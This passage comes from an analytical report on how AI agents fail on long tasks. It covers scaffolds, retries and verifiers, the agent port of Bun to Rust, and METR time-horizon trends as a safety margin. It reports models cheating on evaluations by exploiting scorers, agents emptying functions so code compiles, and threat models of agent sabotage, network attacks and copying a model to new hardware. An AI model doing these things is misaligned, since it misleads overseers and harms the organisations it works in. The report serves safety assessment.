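In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence of the error before the failure became visible. Agents acted on this evidence in 7 of those runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. One agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

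Wang and colleagues describe another case, in which a warning was lost. A team of agents was repairing a plotting program whose slider blocked other controls. One agent wrote a test, but it opened a window that somebody had to operate by hand, so it printed only a message about fonts. The agent reported that the problem was solved but added that its output was just an example. The planning agent thanked it for the results, declared the repair tested and ended the task.

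In the 95 failed runs, no response removed the error from the agents' record. Typically the agents changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the error, so they repeated the same loop with different actions. This finding is weak evidence of how often recovery works in general, because a run in which the agents corrected the error would probably have succeeded and so wouldn't be among the 95.

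In 35 runs, restoring the agents' own state to just before the fault would have been enough to recover from it. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the agents would have repeated it. In the remaining four, it had spread to information the agents shared. This suggests that recurring faults outnumber slips by about three to two.

The proportion is uncertain. Claude, a language model, did all the annotating, and nobody has checked how far human annotators would agree with it. In the 88 runs that already had a human label, Claude's choice of step fell within one step of that label 59% of the time. Claude judged each run from a single trajectory, and nobody restored the agents and reran them, so it could see that a plan was wrong but not whether the agents would choose that plan again. The collections of runs date from 2025, and most of the agent systems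 are older than that. In about 16 of the runs, a content filter stopped the lead agent and the scaffold supplied a final answer that no agent wrote, so those endings are not evidence about planning.

### The value of recovery

Wang and colleagues use a small model to show why recovery matters. A run is either clean, contaminated by an uncorrected error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q, while a contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, the recovery rate, or fails irreversibly with probability b. If the run lasts long enough, the agent recovers from a share r/(r + b) of its errors.

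The values q = 3% and b = 5% are illustrations, not estimates. A run has a 5% chance of being clean after 100 steps with no recovery, and a 58% chance with a recovery rate of 25% per step.

Rahman and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of where real agents might lie. An agent that recovered from 30.5% of its errors, their overall figure, would have a 14% chance of being clean after 100 steps, and one that recovered from 72%, their figure for software, would have a 42% chance. These probabilities only illustrate the size of the effect, since the model's q and b come from different data.

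Wang and colleagues conclude that survival over a long run depends mainly on the recovery rate. In their model, however, the error rate matters just as much, because the chance of failure per step is roughly the error rate, q, multiplied by the share of errors from which the agent doesn't recover. Starting from the 14% case, halving either factor raises the chance of a clean run to 35%. Developers can therefore lengthen the tasks that agents finish by reducing either one, and an assessor who tracks only how often agents make mistakes will miss the gains from better recovery.

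The model also fits Zhao's estimate that the hazard rises within a task. A run can't fail for good until it is contaminated, so the hazard starts at zero, climbs as more runs pick up errors, and then levels off.

### Planning and memory

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks to see where agents fail. They measure a task's length as the fewest useful actions a perfect agent would need. For example, finding and buying a pair of headphones for under $200 takes eight actions. They added necessary steps or joined several tasks into one, then collected more than 3,100 trajectories from GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 working with websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot.

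Success rates held steady or declined slowly at first and then collapsed. The collapse came very early for websites and later for operating systems and databases. If every added part carried the same independent risk, success rates would fall fastest at the start, so a plateau followed by a collapse again suggests that the risk of failure at each part rises as the task goes on.

The researchers sorted the failures into seven causes and report that planning errors and memory problems dominate as tasks get longer. Planning errors come early and are hard to undo because later steps depend on them. In one of their examples, an agent building a database table fails to exclude deleted records, and every later analysis uses that table. The omission may have been a slip, but rerunning the later analyses gives the same inflated result.

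The evidence on memory conflicts. Wang, Bai and colleagues attribute 27.5% of failures to lost information, forgotten constraints and false assumptions combined, so memory problems account for less than that. Rahman and colleagues attribute only 1.2% of mistakes to memory. Some of the gap comes from definitions. When an agent breaks a rule that is still in the text it was given, Wang, Bai and colleagues call this forgetting, whereas Rahman and colleagues have a planning category for ignored instructions. A language model did most of the sorting for both groups, and Wang, Bai and colleagues checked its labels against one person's on only 40 runs. Whether the failures come from memory or planning affects how long the weakness will last, because a better scaffold might keep reminding the agent of a rule, but it is less obvious how it would correct a plan that was wrong from the start.

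### The mixture, and its effect on danger

In their studies of agent runs, Rahman, Wang, and Wang and Bai all found that many long tasks fail because the agent makes an early wrong decision or forms a wrong belief and keeps building on it. These studies do not establish whether the agent would make the same mistake in a new run. Wang and colleagues judged that most faults would recur, while Hägele and colleagues found that failures became less consistent as runs grew longer. Hägele and colleagues have stronger evidence on this point because they repeated the tasks, but their tasks were much shorter than a day's work.

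The two results are compatible if an agent often picks a wrong plan by chance and then sticks to it. The error would then be systematic within a run but random between runs. This doesn't explain all failures, because about two thirds of GPT-5's failures on METR's two-hour tasks were on tasks it never solved. The evidence therefore suggests that perhaps a third of failures on tasks near an agent's horizon come from chance, often through an early choice that sticks, and the rest come from tasks the agent can't do at all. The one-third estimate rests on one model and on a guess about the tasks it solved only some of the time.

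Weak recovery limits some dangers. An agent sabotaging an organisation for months gets little feedback, because it receives no clear signal when a colleague becomes suspicious. If Rahman and colleagues are right about feedback, such an agent would rarely correct its mistakes. It is less clear whether weak recovery limits network attacks. The intruder works in a command line, where recovery was rare, but it learns at once whether a password works, much as a software agent learns whether a test passes.

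Weak recovery also hides danger. An agent that can't correct a false belief may keep going, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. If a run ends without a visible error, the agent's owner may trust work that is wrong and give the agent more access. Evaluators can mistake repeated failures for inability. If an agent has a 10% chance of completing an attack on each run, there is a 35% chance that ten runs will all fail.

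Evaluators could find out how much of a failure is due to inability by returning a failed run to its first mistake, correcting only that step and letting the agent continue. None of the four studies did this. In the failed command-line runs, the median first mistake came at about the seventh step. If correcting that mistake were enough for the agent to finish, weak autonomy would provide almost no safety margin against an attacker who could supply the correction.

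## What scaffolds, decomposition and retries add

Premise 3 is that nobody can cheaply repair agents' failures on long tasks. An attacker doesn't have to correct an agent's mistakes if software can do it. Retraining a model takes money and access to its weights, but anyone who can use a model can change the scaffold around it. A scaffold can run the agent again, choose among finished runs, take a vote on each step, save progress, or split the work among many agents that share notes and tests. Each of these methods repairs only some kinds of error.

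### Trying again

If an agent has a 10% chance of finishing each task on any try, and the tries are independent, then at least one of 20 tries succeeds 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Another agent might always succeed on a tenth of its tasks and always fail on the rest. Its average success rate is also 10%, but retrying doesn't help. An evaluator who ran each task once could not tell these agents apart. The table adds a third agent, which succeeds 20% of the time on half its tasks and never on the rest.

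| Agent with a 10% average | 1 try | 5 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same 10% chance on every task | 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 20% chance on half the tasks, none on the rest | 10% | 34% | 49% | 50% |
| Certain on one task in ten, none on the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Retries fix random errors but not systematic ones, so however many times an agent retries, its success rate can't exceed the share of tasks it can sometimes complete.

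Retries also help only if someone can recognise a success. A person with 20 results, two of them right, gains nothing without a way to tell which two. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right results and 10% of wrong ones. In 100 runs with ten successes, it accepts nine right results and nine wrong ones, so an accepted result is right only half the time, and more runs don't change that. If the checker accepted only 1% of wrong results, 91% of the accepted results would be right. When successes are rarer, the checker has to be more accurate for its accepted results to be equally reliable.

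Some goals have a nearly perfect checker. A password, for example, either opens an account or doesn't. Other goals have none, such as planning a research programme whose value will be clear only in a year.

### Choosing among finished runs

When no automatic test is available, another model can check the agent's work. Rahman and colleagues used the mistakes they had marked in agents' runs to train Scout, a small verifier with four billion parameters. Scout reads several finished runs of the same task and estimates the probability that each is correct. The scaffold then keeps the run with the highest score, without retraining the agent.

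| Benchmark | Runs per task | One attempt | Run chosen by Scout | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 5 | 81.8% | 90.2% | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | about 3 | 75.6% | 78.0% | 10% |
| BixBench (biological data) | 16 | 50.1% | 53.2% | 6% |

The gain on Terminal-Bench is large, but the benchmark has only 89 tasks, so it amounts to seven or eight more solved tasks. Most of Scout's training runs also came from command-line work. On BixBench, which tests a kind of work absent from Scout's training, choosing among 16 runs gained only three points. If the runs had failed independently, at least one of the 16 would almost always have succeeded. So either the agents failed in the same way on many tasks, or Scout couldn't identify the good runs.

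The baselines for Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench are single attempts by Claude Opus 4.6. On SWE-bench, Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 76.8% in a single attempt, so Scout beat the best single agent in the comparison by 1.2 points.

A poor checker can lower the success rate. When Gemini 3 Flash chose among the same Terminal-Bench runs, success fell to 80.9%, slightly below that of a single attempt. The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84.3%. On SWE-bench, Flash did better than Pro, at 77.4% to 75.8%. A small specialised model beat both, so a better checker need not be more expensive.

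Rahman and colleagues suggest that a verifier could also stop an agent at its first mistake and let it backtrack. They tested a verifier only for choosing among finished runs. Stopping early would be more useful on a long task, where a complete second run is expensive, but the verifier would have to catch the mistake as it happens.

### Voting on small steps

A scaffold can also check for errors at every step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 99% of moves right would make its first mistake after about 100 moves on average.

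The scaffold asks the model for the next move again and again, each time in a fresh call, until one answer is v votes ahead of every other. Suppose each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes go to the same wrong move, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right move v ahead. Swapping every vote gives a mirror-image sequence that ends with the wrong move v ahead. The original sequence has v more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^v times as likely as its mirror image. These are therefore the odds that the vote picks the right move, and the chance of getting all s moves right is

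P = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^v)^(−s)

With a 1% error rate, a single vote gives odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the right move, and each extra vote of lead multiplies those odds by 99.

| Lead required (v) | Average votes per move | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 | almost none |
| 2 | 2.04 | 1 in 9,800 | almost none |
| 3 | 3.06 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
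| 4 | 4.08 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Requiring a lead of four votes instead of three costs a third more and raises the chance of success from 34% to 99%. A puzzle 99 times as long would need a lead only one vote larger for the same chance of success. Error correction similarly makes computer memory dependable even though single bits sometimes flip.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, with a voting lead of three. The formula then gives at least a 95% chance of solving the puzzle if the model's error rate per move is below about 0.36%. Their one full run got every move right.

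The votes were not fully independent. In a few positions the model was much more likely to err, for no apparent reason, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. The researchers reduced this problem by discarding any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. The error rate rose from about one in 1,000 for short answers to about one in ten for answers past 700 tokens, because a confused model tends to write at length. If the model had favoured a wrong move at even one position, voting would have made an error there more likely. For example, if a model picks the right move 40% of the time and the same wrong move 60% of the time, requiring a lead of four votes selects the right move only 16% of the time.

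Voting therefore corrects random errors but amplifies systematic ones. Systematic errors are rare in the puzzle because the researchers had removed their usual sources. They put the winning strategy in every prompt, so no agent had to plan, and they defined each step in advance as one move. The position of the disks contains everything an agent needs to know, so agents had nothing to remember. Each position has one right answer, so the scaffold could count votes by exact match, whereas two good repairs to a program may share hardly any lines. The researchers also knew every right answer and could measure the error rate before choosing how large a lead to require. Meyerson and colleagues say that they tested the execution of a plan and left planning to later work, apart from promising early trials on multiplying long numbers.

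The steps also have to be small. If each agent made 1,000 moves between votes, two answers would agree so rarely that the cost would rise by a factor of roughly 20,000. Voting can't be applied directly to an hour of work, and most work doesn't come divided into small steps.

The scheme would still be powerful wherever its conditions held. If all the failures on AISI's 32-step simulated attack were independent slips, requiring a two-vote lead at each step would raise the chance of finishing it from 30% to 95%. Voting also happens before the agent acts, so wrong votes set off no alarms. But 95% is an upper limit that real attacks would not reach, because the attacker doesn't know the steps in advance and a model that lacks the skill for step 12 will vote for the wrong command.

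### Splitting a plan among fresh agents

A month-long project doesn't come with a list of steps, but someone could split it into parts that take a day or two and give each part to a fresh agent. Whether this helps depends on how the hazard rate changes during a task.

Splitting a long plan among fresh agents doesn't change the chance of success if the hazard rate is constant, and lowers it if the hazard rate falls over time. For example, under a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6, a single agent with a 12-hour horizon has a 4% chance of completing a 160-hour plan. If the plan is split into ten 16-hour parts, a fresh agent has a 44% chance on each part, and the chance that all ten succeed is 0.03%, about 140 times lower. This is because each new agent goes through the risky early period again, while a single agent goes through it only once. Dividing the plan and combining the results can also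 fail.

This argument assumes that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task. As Zhao showed, the falling hazard in the data may instead come from mixing easy and hard tasks. If so, a fresh agent would do as well on the later parts of an easy project as the agent that began it, and splitting the project would do no harm. If the hazard rises within tasks, as Zhao's estimates suggest, splitting would help.

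The argument also assumes that each part gets only one try. A checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the files and the agent's record, lets the scaffold repeat a failed part without repeating the rest. With up to five independent tries at each part, each part succeeds 94% of the time and all ten succeed 56% of the time. Five tries at the whole plan would take at least as much work and succeed only 17% of the time. Splitting a task can therefore be much better or much worse than leaving one agent alone, depending on whether the parts are checked.

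Reaching that 56% requires a reliable check at the end of every part, because a checkpoint will also save a wrong result that looks right. Most failed runs in Rahman and colleagues' data ended on a step that looked correct. Every part must also be within the agent's ability. If each part has a 10% chance of being impossible for the agent, the plan can succeed at most 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), however many times the agent retries each part.

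Checkpoints can repair an error if someone notices it and its effects are limited to what was saved. Rahman and colleagues' safety audit found 65 unsafe actions that the task didn't require, mostly overwritten files, deleted data and destroyed databases. Three quarters were irreversible, but restoring a copy made beforehand would have undone many of them. Restoring a copy can't recall a sent email or undo an alarm that a security team has already seen, so an agent that is detected while attacking a network can recover its own files but can't become undetected again.

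A restored agent also needs information that it lacked the first time, or it may return to the same plan. Wang and colleagues judged that this would happen in most of the failed runs they studied.

### The port of Bun to Rust

The methods above have mostly been tested on benchmarks and puzzles. In May 2026, a team at Anthropic used several of them together to translate Bun, a large program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines in 1,448 files. AI agents finished the translation in 11 days, with about 64 running at once at the peak, for about $165,000 at list prices.

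Sumner created Bun, which Anthropic bought in December 2025, and he used a version of Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic had not yet released. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. At 160 hours a month, that is 5,760 hours of work, or 360 times the 16 hours beyond which METR doesn't trust its measurements. The agents cost about $29 for each of those estimated hours. The estimate is his own and his employer sells the model, but the result is in use. Willison (2026) found the number of a Bun version that hadn't yet been released in his installed copy of Claude Code, which fits Sumner's claim that Claude Code now runs on the Rust version.

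Sumner made the plan, which was to translate everything at once and keep the structure of the old code. He set up about 50 automated loops, each with its own goal, such as translating the files or fixing failed tests. In a typical loop, one agent did a small piece of work, two others reviewed it, and a fourth applied their corrections. This division kept each agent's task short, so no agent had to hold the whole project in its record. But a bad instruction still goes to every agent at once. When Sumner asked the agents to get all the code to compile (to turn into a program that the computer can run), some replaced the functions that had errors with empty ones. This stopped a few hours after he changed the instructions.

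Before agents began translating Bun from Zig to Rust, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each pattern, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide. Agents then wrote a second file on how long each piece of data must stay in memory. Every later agent worked from both files. Notes like these fix forgotten constraints and inconsistency between agents, but they work less well for unfinished tasks. One agent wrote a temporary value into the code, with a comment that a later phase would replace it. The value was still there after the merge, and it reduced the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded.

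**Tests.** The agents got much of their feedback from the compiler and from Bun's existing tests. At one point the compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which the loops divided among the agents. Once the code ran, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days. The tests make more than a million separate checks, and they worked on both versions because they were written in a different language from Bun itself. Agents rarely catch their own errors without this kind of feedback. According to Rahman and colleagues, an agent that gets no error message notices its first mistake in only about one run in seven.

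**Reviewers.** The reviewing agents were told to find faults and saw only the changed code, not the author's reasoning. This helps against false beliefs that the author formed while working, because the reviewer doesn't inherit them. It helps less against misunderstandings that the author and reviewer share because they are the same model. After every test had passed, Sumner's team found 19 faults that the translation had introduced, and has since fixed them. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, the writing agents, the reviewers and the tests all missed a line that both checked a value and did some necessary work. In Zig the work always happened, but in Rust the whole line is removed from the released version of the program.

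Running 64 agents in parallel made the port fast, but it didn't make any of them more reliable, and at first it created new errors. About two minutes after Sumner started the loop on all the files, one agent set aside the uncommitted changes in the shared folder, another brought them back, and then one of the agents reset the folder to its last saved state. They were undoing each other's work with commands that programmers use as checkpoints. Giving every agent its own copy of the code would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned the commands and split the agents among four copies.

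The port is closer to METR's thousand separate mathematics problems than to debugging a complex system. The old program specified exactly what the new one had to do, the agents could translate most files one by one, and a check followed almost every piece of work. The work was not entirely separable, because the agents had to reorganise parts of the code that had circular dependencies. Even so, few projects start with a complete description of the finished product and a million checks.

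Sumner also supervised the agents, spending most of the 11 days reading their output, looking for problems and having Claude change the loops. Nobody ran the same port without a supervisor, so it is hard to say how much he contributed. His corrections were few and short compared with the amount of work, but without them the agents might have kept emptying functions until the compiler reported no errors.

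### How much of the gap scaffolds close

METR's formula can express Scout's gains as time horizons. Multiplying an agent's odds of success by r is equivalent to multiplying its horizon by r^(1/β). On Terminal-Bench, Scout raised the odds from 4.5 to 1 to 9.2 to 1, which with a β of 0.86 is equivalent to making the horizon 2.3 times as long. The gains on SWE-bench and BixBench are equivalent to making it about 1.2 times as long.

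If the same gains applied to much longer tasks, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would go from a 10% chance of completing a month-long task to 18% with the larger gain and 11% with the smaller. This estimate is rough because nobody has tested Scout on month-long tasks, and long runs are harder to judge than short ones. But it suggests that when a harmful task is thirteen times as long as an agent's horizon, choosing among finished runs closes only a small part of the gap.

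Switching from one general-purpose scaffold to another may add little. Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern of failure under all four scaffolds they examined and attribute the differences to the tasks. That comparison is weak because the scaffolds didn't all run the same tasks. None of the four was built around voting or teams of reviewers.

The Bun port shows a much larger effect, on a project hundreds of times as long as any horizon METR can measure reliably. The work was divisible and a person made the plan, so the result doesn't mean that scaffolding multiplied the model's horizon by 360. But the gain didn't require retraining, and the cost was small for a company or a government. The loops ran on a feature of Claude Code, a commercial product, so an attacker wouldn't have to build that feature.

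Premise 3 is therefore false for long tasks that can be split into parts and checked along the way. This includes some harmful tasks. An agent looking for software flaws can test each one by trying to exploit it, and an agent trying to copy a model to a new computer can check whether the copy runs. For such tasks, an evaluator who tests a single agent in a simple loop will overestimate the safety margin, perhaps by a lot.

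The premise holds up better where a plan is wrong from the start, the model lacks a skill, or nobody can tell good work from bad until much later. Running a research programme involves all three problems, though a human expert who chose the questions could supply much of what is missing. Sabotage over many months is harder still to scaffold. Notes could help an agent keep its story consistent, but they wouldn't supply the missing feedback, and returning to a checkpoint wouldn't restore a colleague's trust.

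## How fast the length of tasks agents can finish has grown

Premise 4 is that evaluators measure the gap well and that it closes slowly enough for safeguards to replace it. A thirteenfold gap between an agent's ability and what a month-long harm requires offers little protection if next year's agents can carry out such a harm. METR's time horizons are the most widely used record of how quickly agents have improved.

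### METR's series of horizons

The table lists some of the leading models from GPT-4 onwards. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task suite and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, so several models have two estimates of their 50% horizon. The last row comes from METR's November 2026 update, which used a newer suite.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon, first suite | 50% horizon, later suites | 80% horizon |
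|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 37 sec |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 60 min | 15 min (first suite) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min | 121 min | 20 min (first suite) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min | 214 min | 25 min (first suite) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min | 320 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 12 h (originally 14.5 h) | about 70 min |
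| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | – | at least 16 h | 4 h |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | about 40 h | – |

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which is why Opus 4.6 has two figures. The January figures for o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 on the enlarged suite predate the correction. The 80% horizons for o3 and GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post by tdo (2025), and the one for Mythos Preview comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam.

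### Why the doubling times differ

METR has published several doubling times for the best 50% horizon. They depend on which models it includes and which suite it uses.

| Models in the calculation | First suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with first-suite results for models before 2023) |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

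The familiar seven-month doubling time is the 196-day figure for the whole period. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, whereas doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 17.

The estimated growth rate depends on the starting date because growth was uneven. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2023, and so did Claude 3 Opus a year later. Starting the calculation in 2024 instead of 2023 leaves out most of that flat year.

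The measured growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its suite, its horizon estimates rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Opus 4.5 but fell by 35% and 57% for two GPT-4 versions, which made the trend steeper. Over the 32 months between the original GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the first suite and 6.5 times on the enlarged one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. Its 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days.

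Part of the growth in 2024 was also easier than it looked, because models crossed the range between two and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises as tasks get longer. The horizon rose from about four minutes in March to 40 minutes in December, when OpenAI released o1, doubling every 2.7 months. But growth stayed fast above 30 minutes. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from one hour to over five in nine months, doubling every 3.7 months.

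### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's first results on much longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports, citing the technology news site The Information, that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the week is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures normally are, the models succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person about 40 hours. The result applies only to work that a computer can check.

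METR estimated the human times for the added long tasks instead of measuring them. Timing four people on a 40-hour task takes 160 hours of paid work, so 16 such tasks would take as many hours as METR recorded for its entire original suite. Estimates are cheaper, but some in the older suite were off by more than a factor of four, or two doublings. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error that large in a horizon would put it more than seven months ahead of or behind its true place on the trend.

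Other evidence supports a similar figure. The horizon went from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is 5.3 doublings in 18 months, or one every three and a half months, though the two horizons were measured on different suites. Naam also describes an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd used Anthropic's internal index of its models' capabilities and assumed that the old relationship between test scores and time horizons still holds for stronger models.

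### How long the margin lasts

Lead time is how long the safety margin will last at a stated rate of improvement. If the best horizon is H₀ today and doubles every D months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/D)

The margin ends when H(t) reaches the horizon that the harm requires, H*. Setting H(t) equal to H* and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

lead time = D · log₂(H* / H₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed. For example, a working month is 167 hours, which is 10.4 times Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon, or 3.4 doublings. The lead time is 12 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and 24 months if it takes seven. Counting from April 2026, the horizon would reach a working month in April 2027 or April 2028.

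GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon is 2.1 doublings short of a month-long task, which would take seven months at the faster pace and 14 at the slower. Counting from September 2026, the slower pace gives November 2027. The faster pace again gives April 2027, because the horizon grew from 16 to 40 hours at close to that pace. At either pace, the best agents would have an even chance of finishing a month-long, checkable software task before the end of 2027.

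A large margin lasts less time than its size suggests, because the horizon grows exponentially. A harmful task that takes a skilled person a working year is twelve times as long as one that takes a month, but the horizon reaches it after only 3.6 more doublings, or 13 more months at the faster pace.

Every quantity in the formula is uncertain, so the next table varies them one at a time, starting from a present horizon of 40 hours, a doubling time of 3.6 months and a month-long harmful task that must succeed half the time. A negative lead time means models passed the threshold that many months before September 2026.

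| Uncertain quantity | Range | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Present horizon | 92 hours to 17 hours | 3 to 12 months |
| Doubling time | 3 to 7 months | 6 to 14 months |
| Length of the harmful task | one day to one year | −8 to 20 months |
| Required success rate | 5% to 80% | −10 to 16 months |

The range for the present horizon allows for an error of a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler found that METR's horizons would move that much if the human times had a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people. The last row uses METR's formula with the β of 0.86 from earlier sections, which gives an agent a 5% chance of finishing a month-long task if its 50% horizon is 5.4 hours. Opus 4.5 had almost exactly that horizon in November 2025.

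The horizon a harm requires is therefore by far the largest source of uncertainty, and it depends on both the length of the task and the success rate needed. If an attacker needs a day-long task to succeed one time in 20, the margin ended 26 months before September 2026. If the harm takes a year and has to succeed 80% of the time, the margin lasts until 29 months after that date. Testing the model alone can't settle which case is closer to the truth. Better measurement of horizons would help, but an assessor who knew the present horizon exactly could still be wrong about the lead time by years.

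The horizon may be shorter on real work. The success rates OpenAI reports for its own researchers' tasks would put the present horizon closer to three hours than 40, and the lead time closer to 21 months than seven.

### How measurement failed in 2026

METR needs tasks that an agent fails as well as tasks that it passes to estimate the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If the agent passes nearly everything, the fitted curve of success rate against task length crosses 50% somewhere beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate depends heavily on a few lucky or unlucky runs.

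This happened with Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The two ends are 3.7 doublings apart, or 13 months of progress at the faster pace. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy." The estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, which had led two months earlier, and Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether progress had sped up or the jump was a statistical accident.

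METR had tried to prevent this. Its January suite had more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or more, which lowered the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already describes the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added Mythos Preview to its chart with the warning about horizons above 16 hours.

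The choice of fitted curve mattered more once models' time horizons went beyond the range of task lengths in the test set. For recent models, METR found that other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If horizons double every 3.6 months, switching curves could add about two months to an assessor's estimated lead time on the 50% measure and remove almost four months on the 80% measure.

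Cheating caused an even larger uncertainty. A model cheats on a task when it gets a pass by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the work. METR looks for such runs with automatic searches and human reviewers, and changes the score where necessary. In June 2026, it reported that the 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours if runs with cheating counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

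No way of counting attempts in which the model cheats is clearly right. Counting them as failures understates its ability if it could also have done the tasks honestly, and counting them as successes overstates its ability if it cheated because it couldn't. The choice could reverse a safety judgement. A month-long task would be 14 months away at the lowest figure and four months away at the middle one, while at the highest the model could already do it more often than not.

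Published measurements also lag behind the models. METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model and often takes much longer to publish. In August, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published horizon. In October, Nguyen and Fithian described a chart that still ended with Mythos Preview, from May. The next update came in November, more than six months after METR added that model. If the best horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it more than triples in that time.

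Companies also use stronger models internally before they release them, so agents could, for example, become able to sabotage their own developer before any public measurement shows it. A developer can test its unreleased models, but outsiders would have to rely on its account of the results.

### Past forecasts and what happened

Kwa and colleagues forecast in March 2025 that the 50% horizon would pass a working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They called this a naive extrapolation and warned that the trend might change. Based on the November figures, the horizon would pass a working month more than a year before mid-2028. Their seven-month doubling time implied a horizon of about six hours by September 2026, and METR has since estimated it at about 40 hours.

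METR's original report also suggested, based on only six data points, that horizons might have been growing faster since 2024, doubling every three to five months. That rate implied a horizon of 13 to 69 hours in September 2026, so the tentative estimate turned out to be much more accurate than the headline one.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected even faster growth. In its *AI 2027* scenario, published in 2025, AI systems speed up their own development, so each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a reader replying to tdo took this as strong evidence against the scenario, because he read its line as reaching four hours at the end of the year. Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, so by this measure the forecast was only a few months early.

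The scenario's forecast was less accurate for the rest of 2026. By Naam's reading, its original chart had models finishing tasks that take people months by November 2026, and tasks of more than a year by the end of 2027. METR's figure for the best models was about a week. The group has since updated its forecasts, and in November its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, returned to an early date, writing that an "intelligence explosion" would happen "in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). He means a period in which AI systems improve AI systems at a rapidly increasing rate.

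### Reasons to expect slower growth

Much of the growth since 2024 may come from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, argues that companies could increase this training quickly while it used a small part of their computing power. Once it takes up a large part, another tenfold increase costs far more, so the length of tasks agents can finish should return in 2026 or 2027 to doubling every seven months. The post also mentions Toby Ord's view that recent gains came mainly from using more computing power to run models, which would run into limits too.

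The cost of chips limits this growth later on, because AI companies have grown partly by buying many more chips each year, and continuing at that rate after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. That limit would not help much with a lead time of seven months, but it matters for harms that need horizons of many years.

In the discussion under the post, readers pointed to the 80% horizon as a sign that the slowdown had begun. It rose from 20 to about 70 minutes in the ten months from o3 to Opus 4.6, doubling every five and a half months, while the 50% horizon doubled about every four. One reader suggested that noise had inflated the recent 50% figures. The case for a slowdown weakened about two months later, when Mythos Preview reached an 80% horizon of four hours. The November doubling time of 3.6 months doesn't indicate a slowdown either, though a figure fitted to several years of models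 could hide a change in the last few months.

### Reasons to expect faster growth

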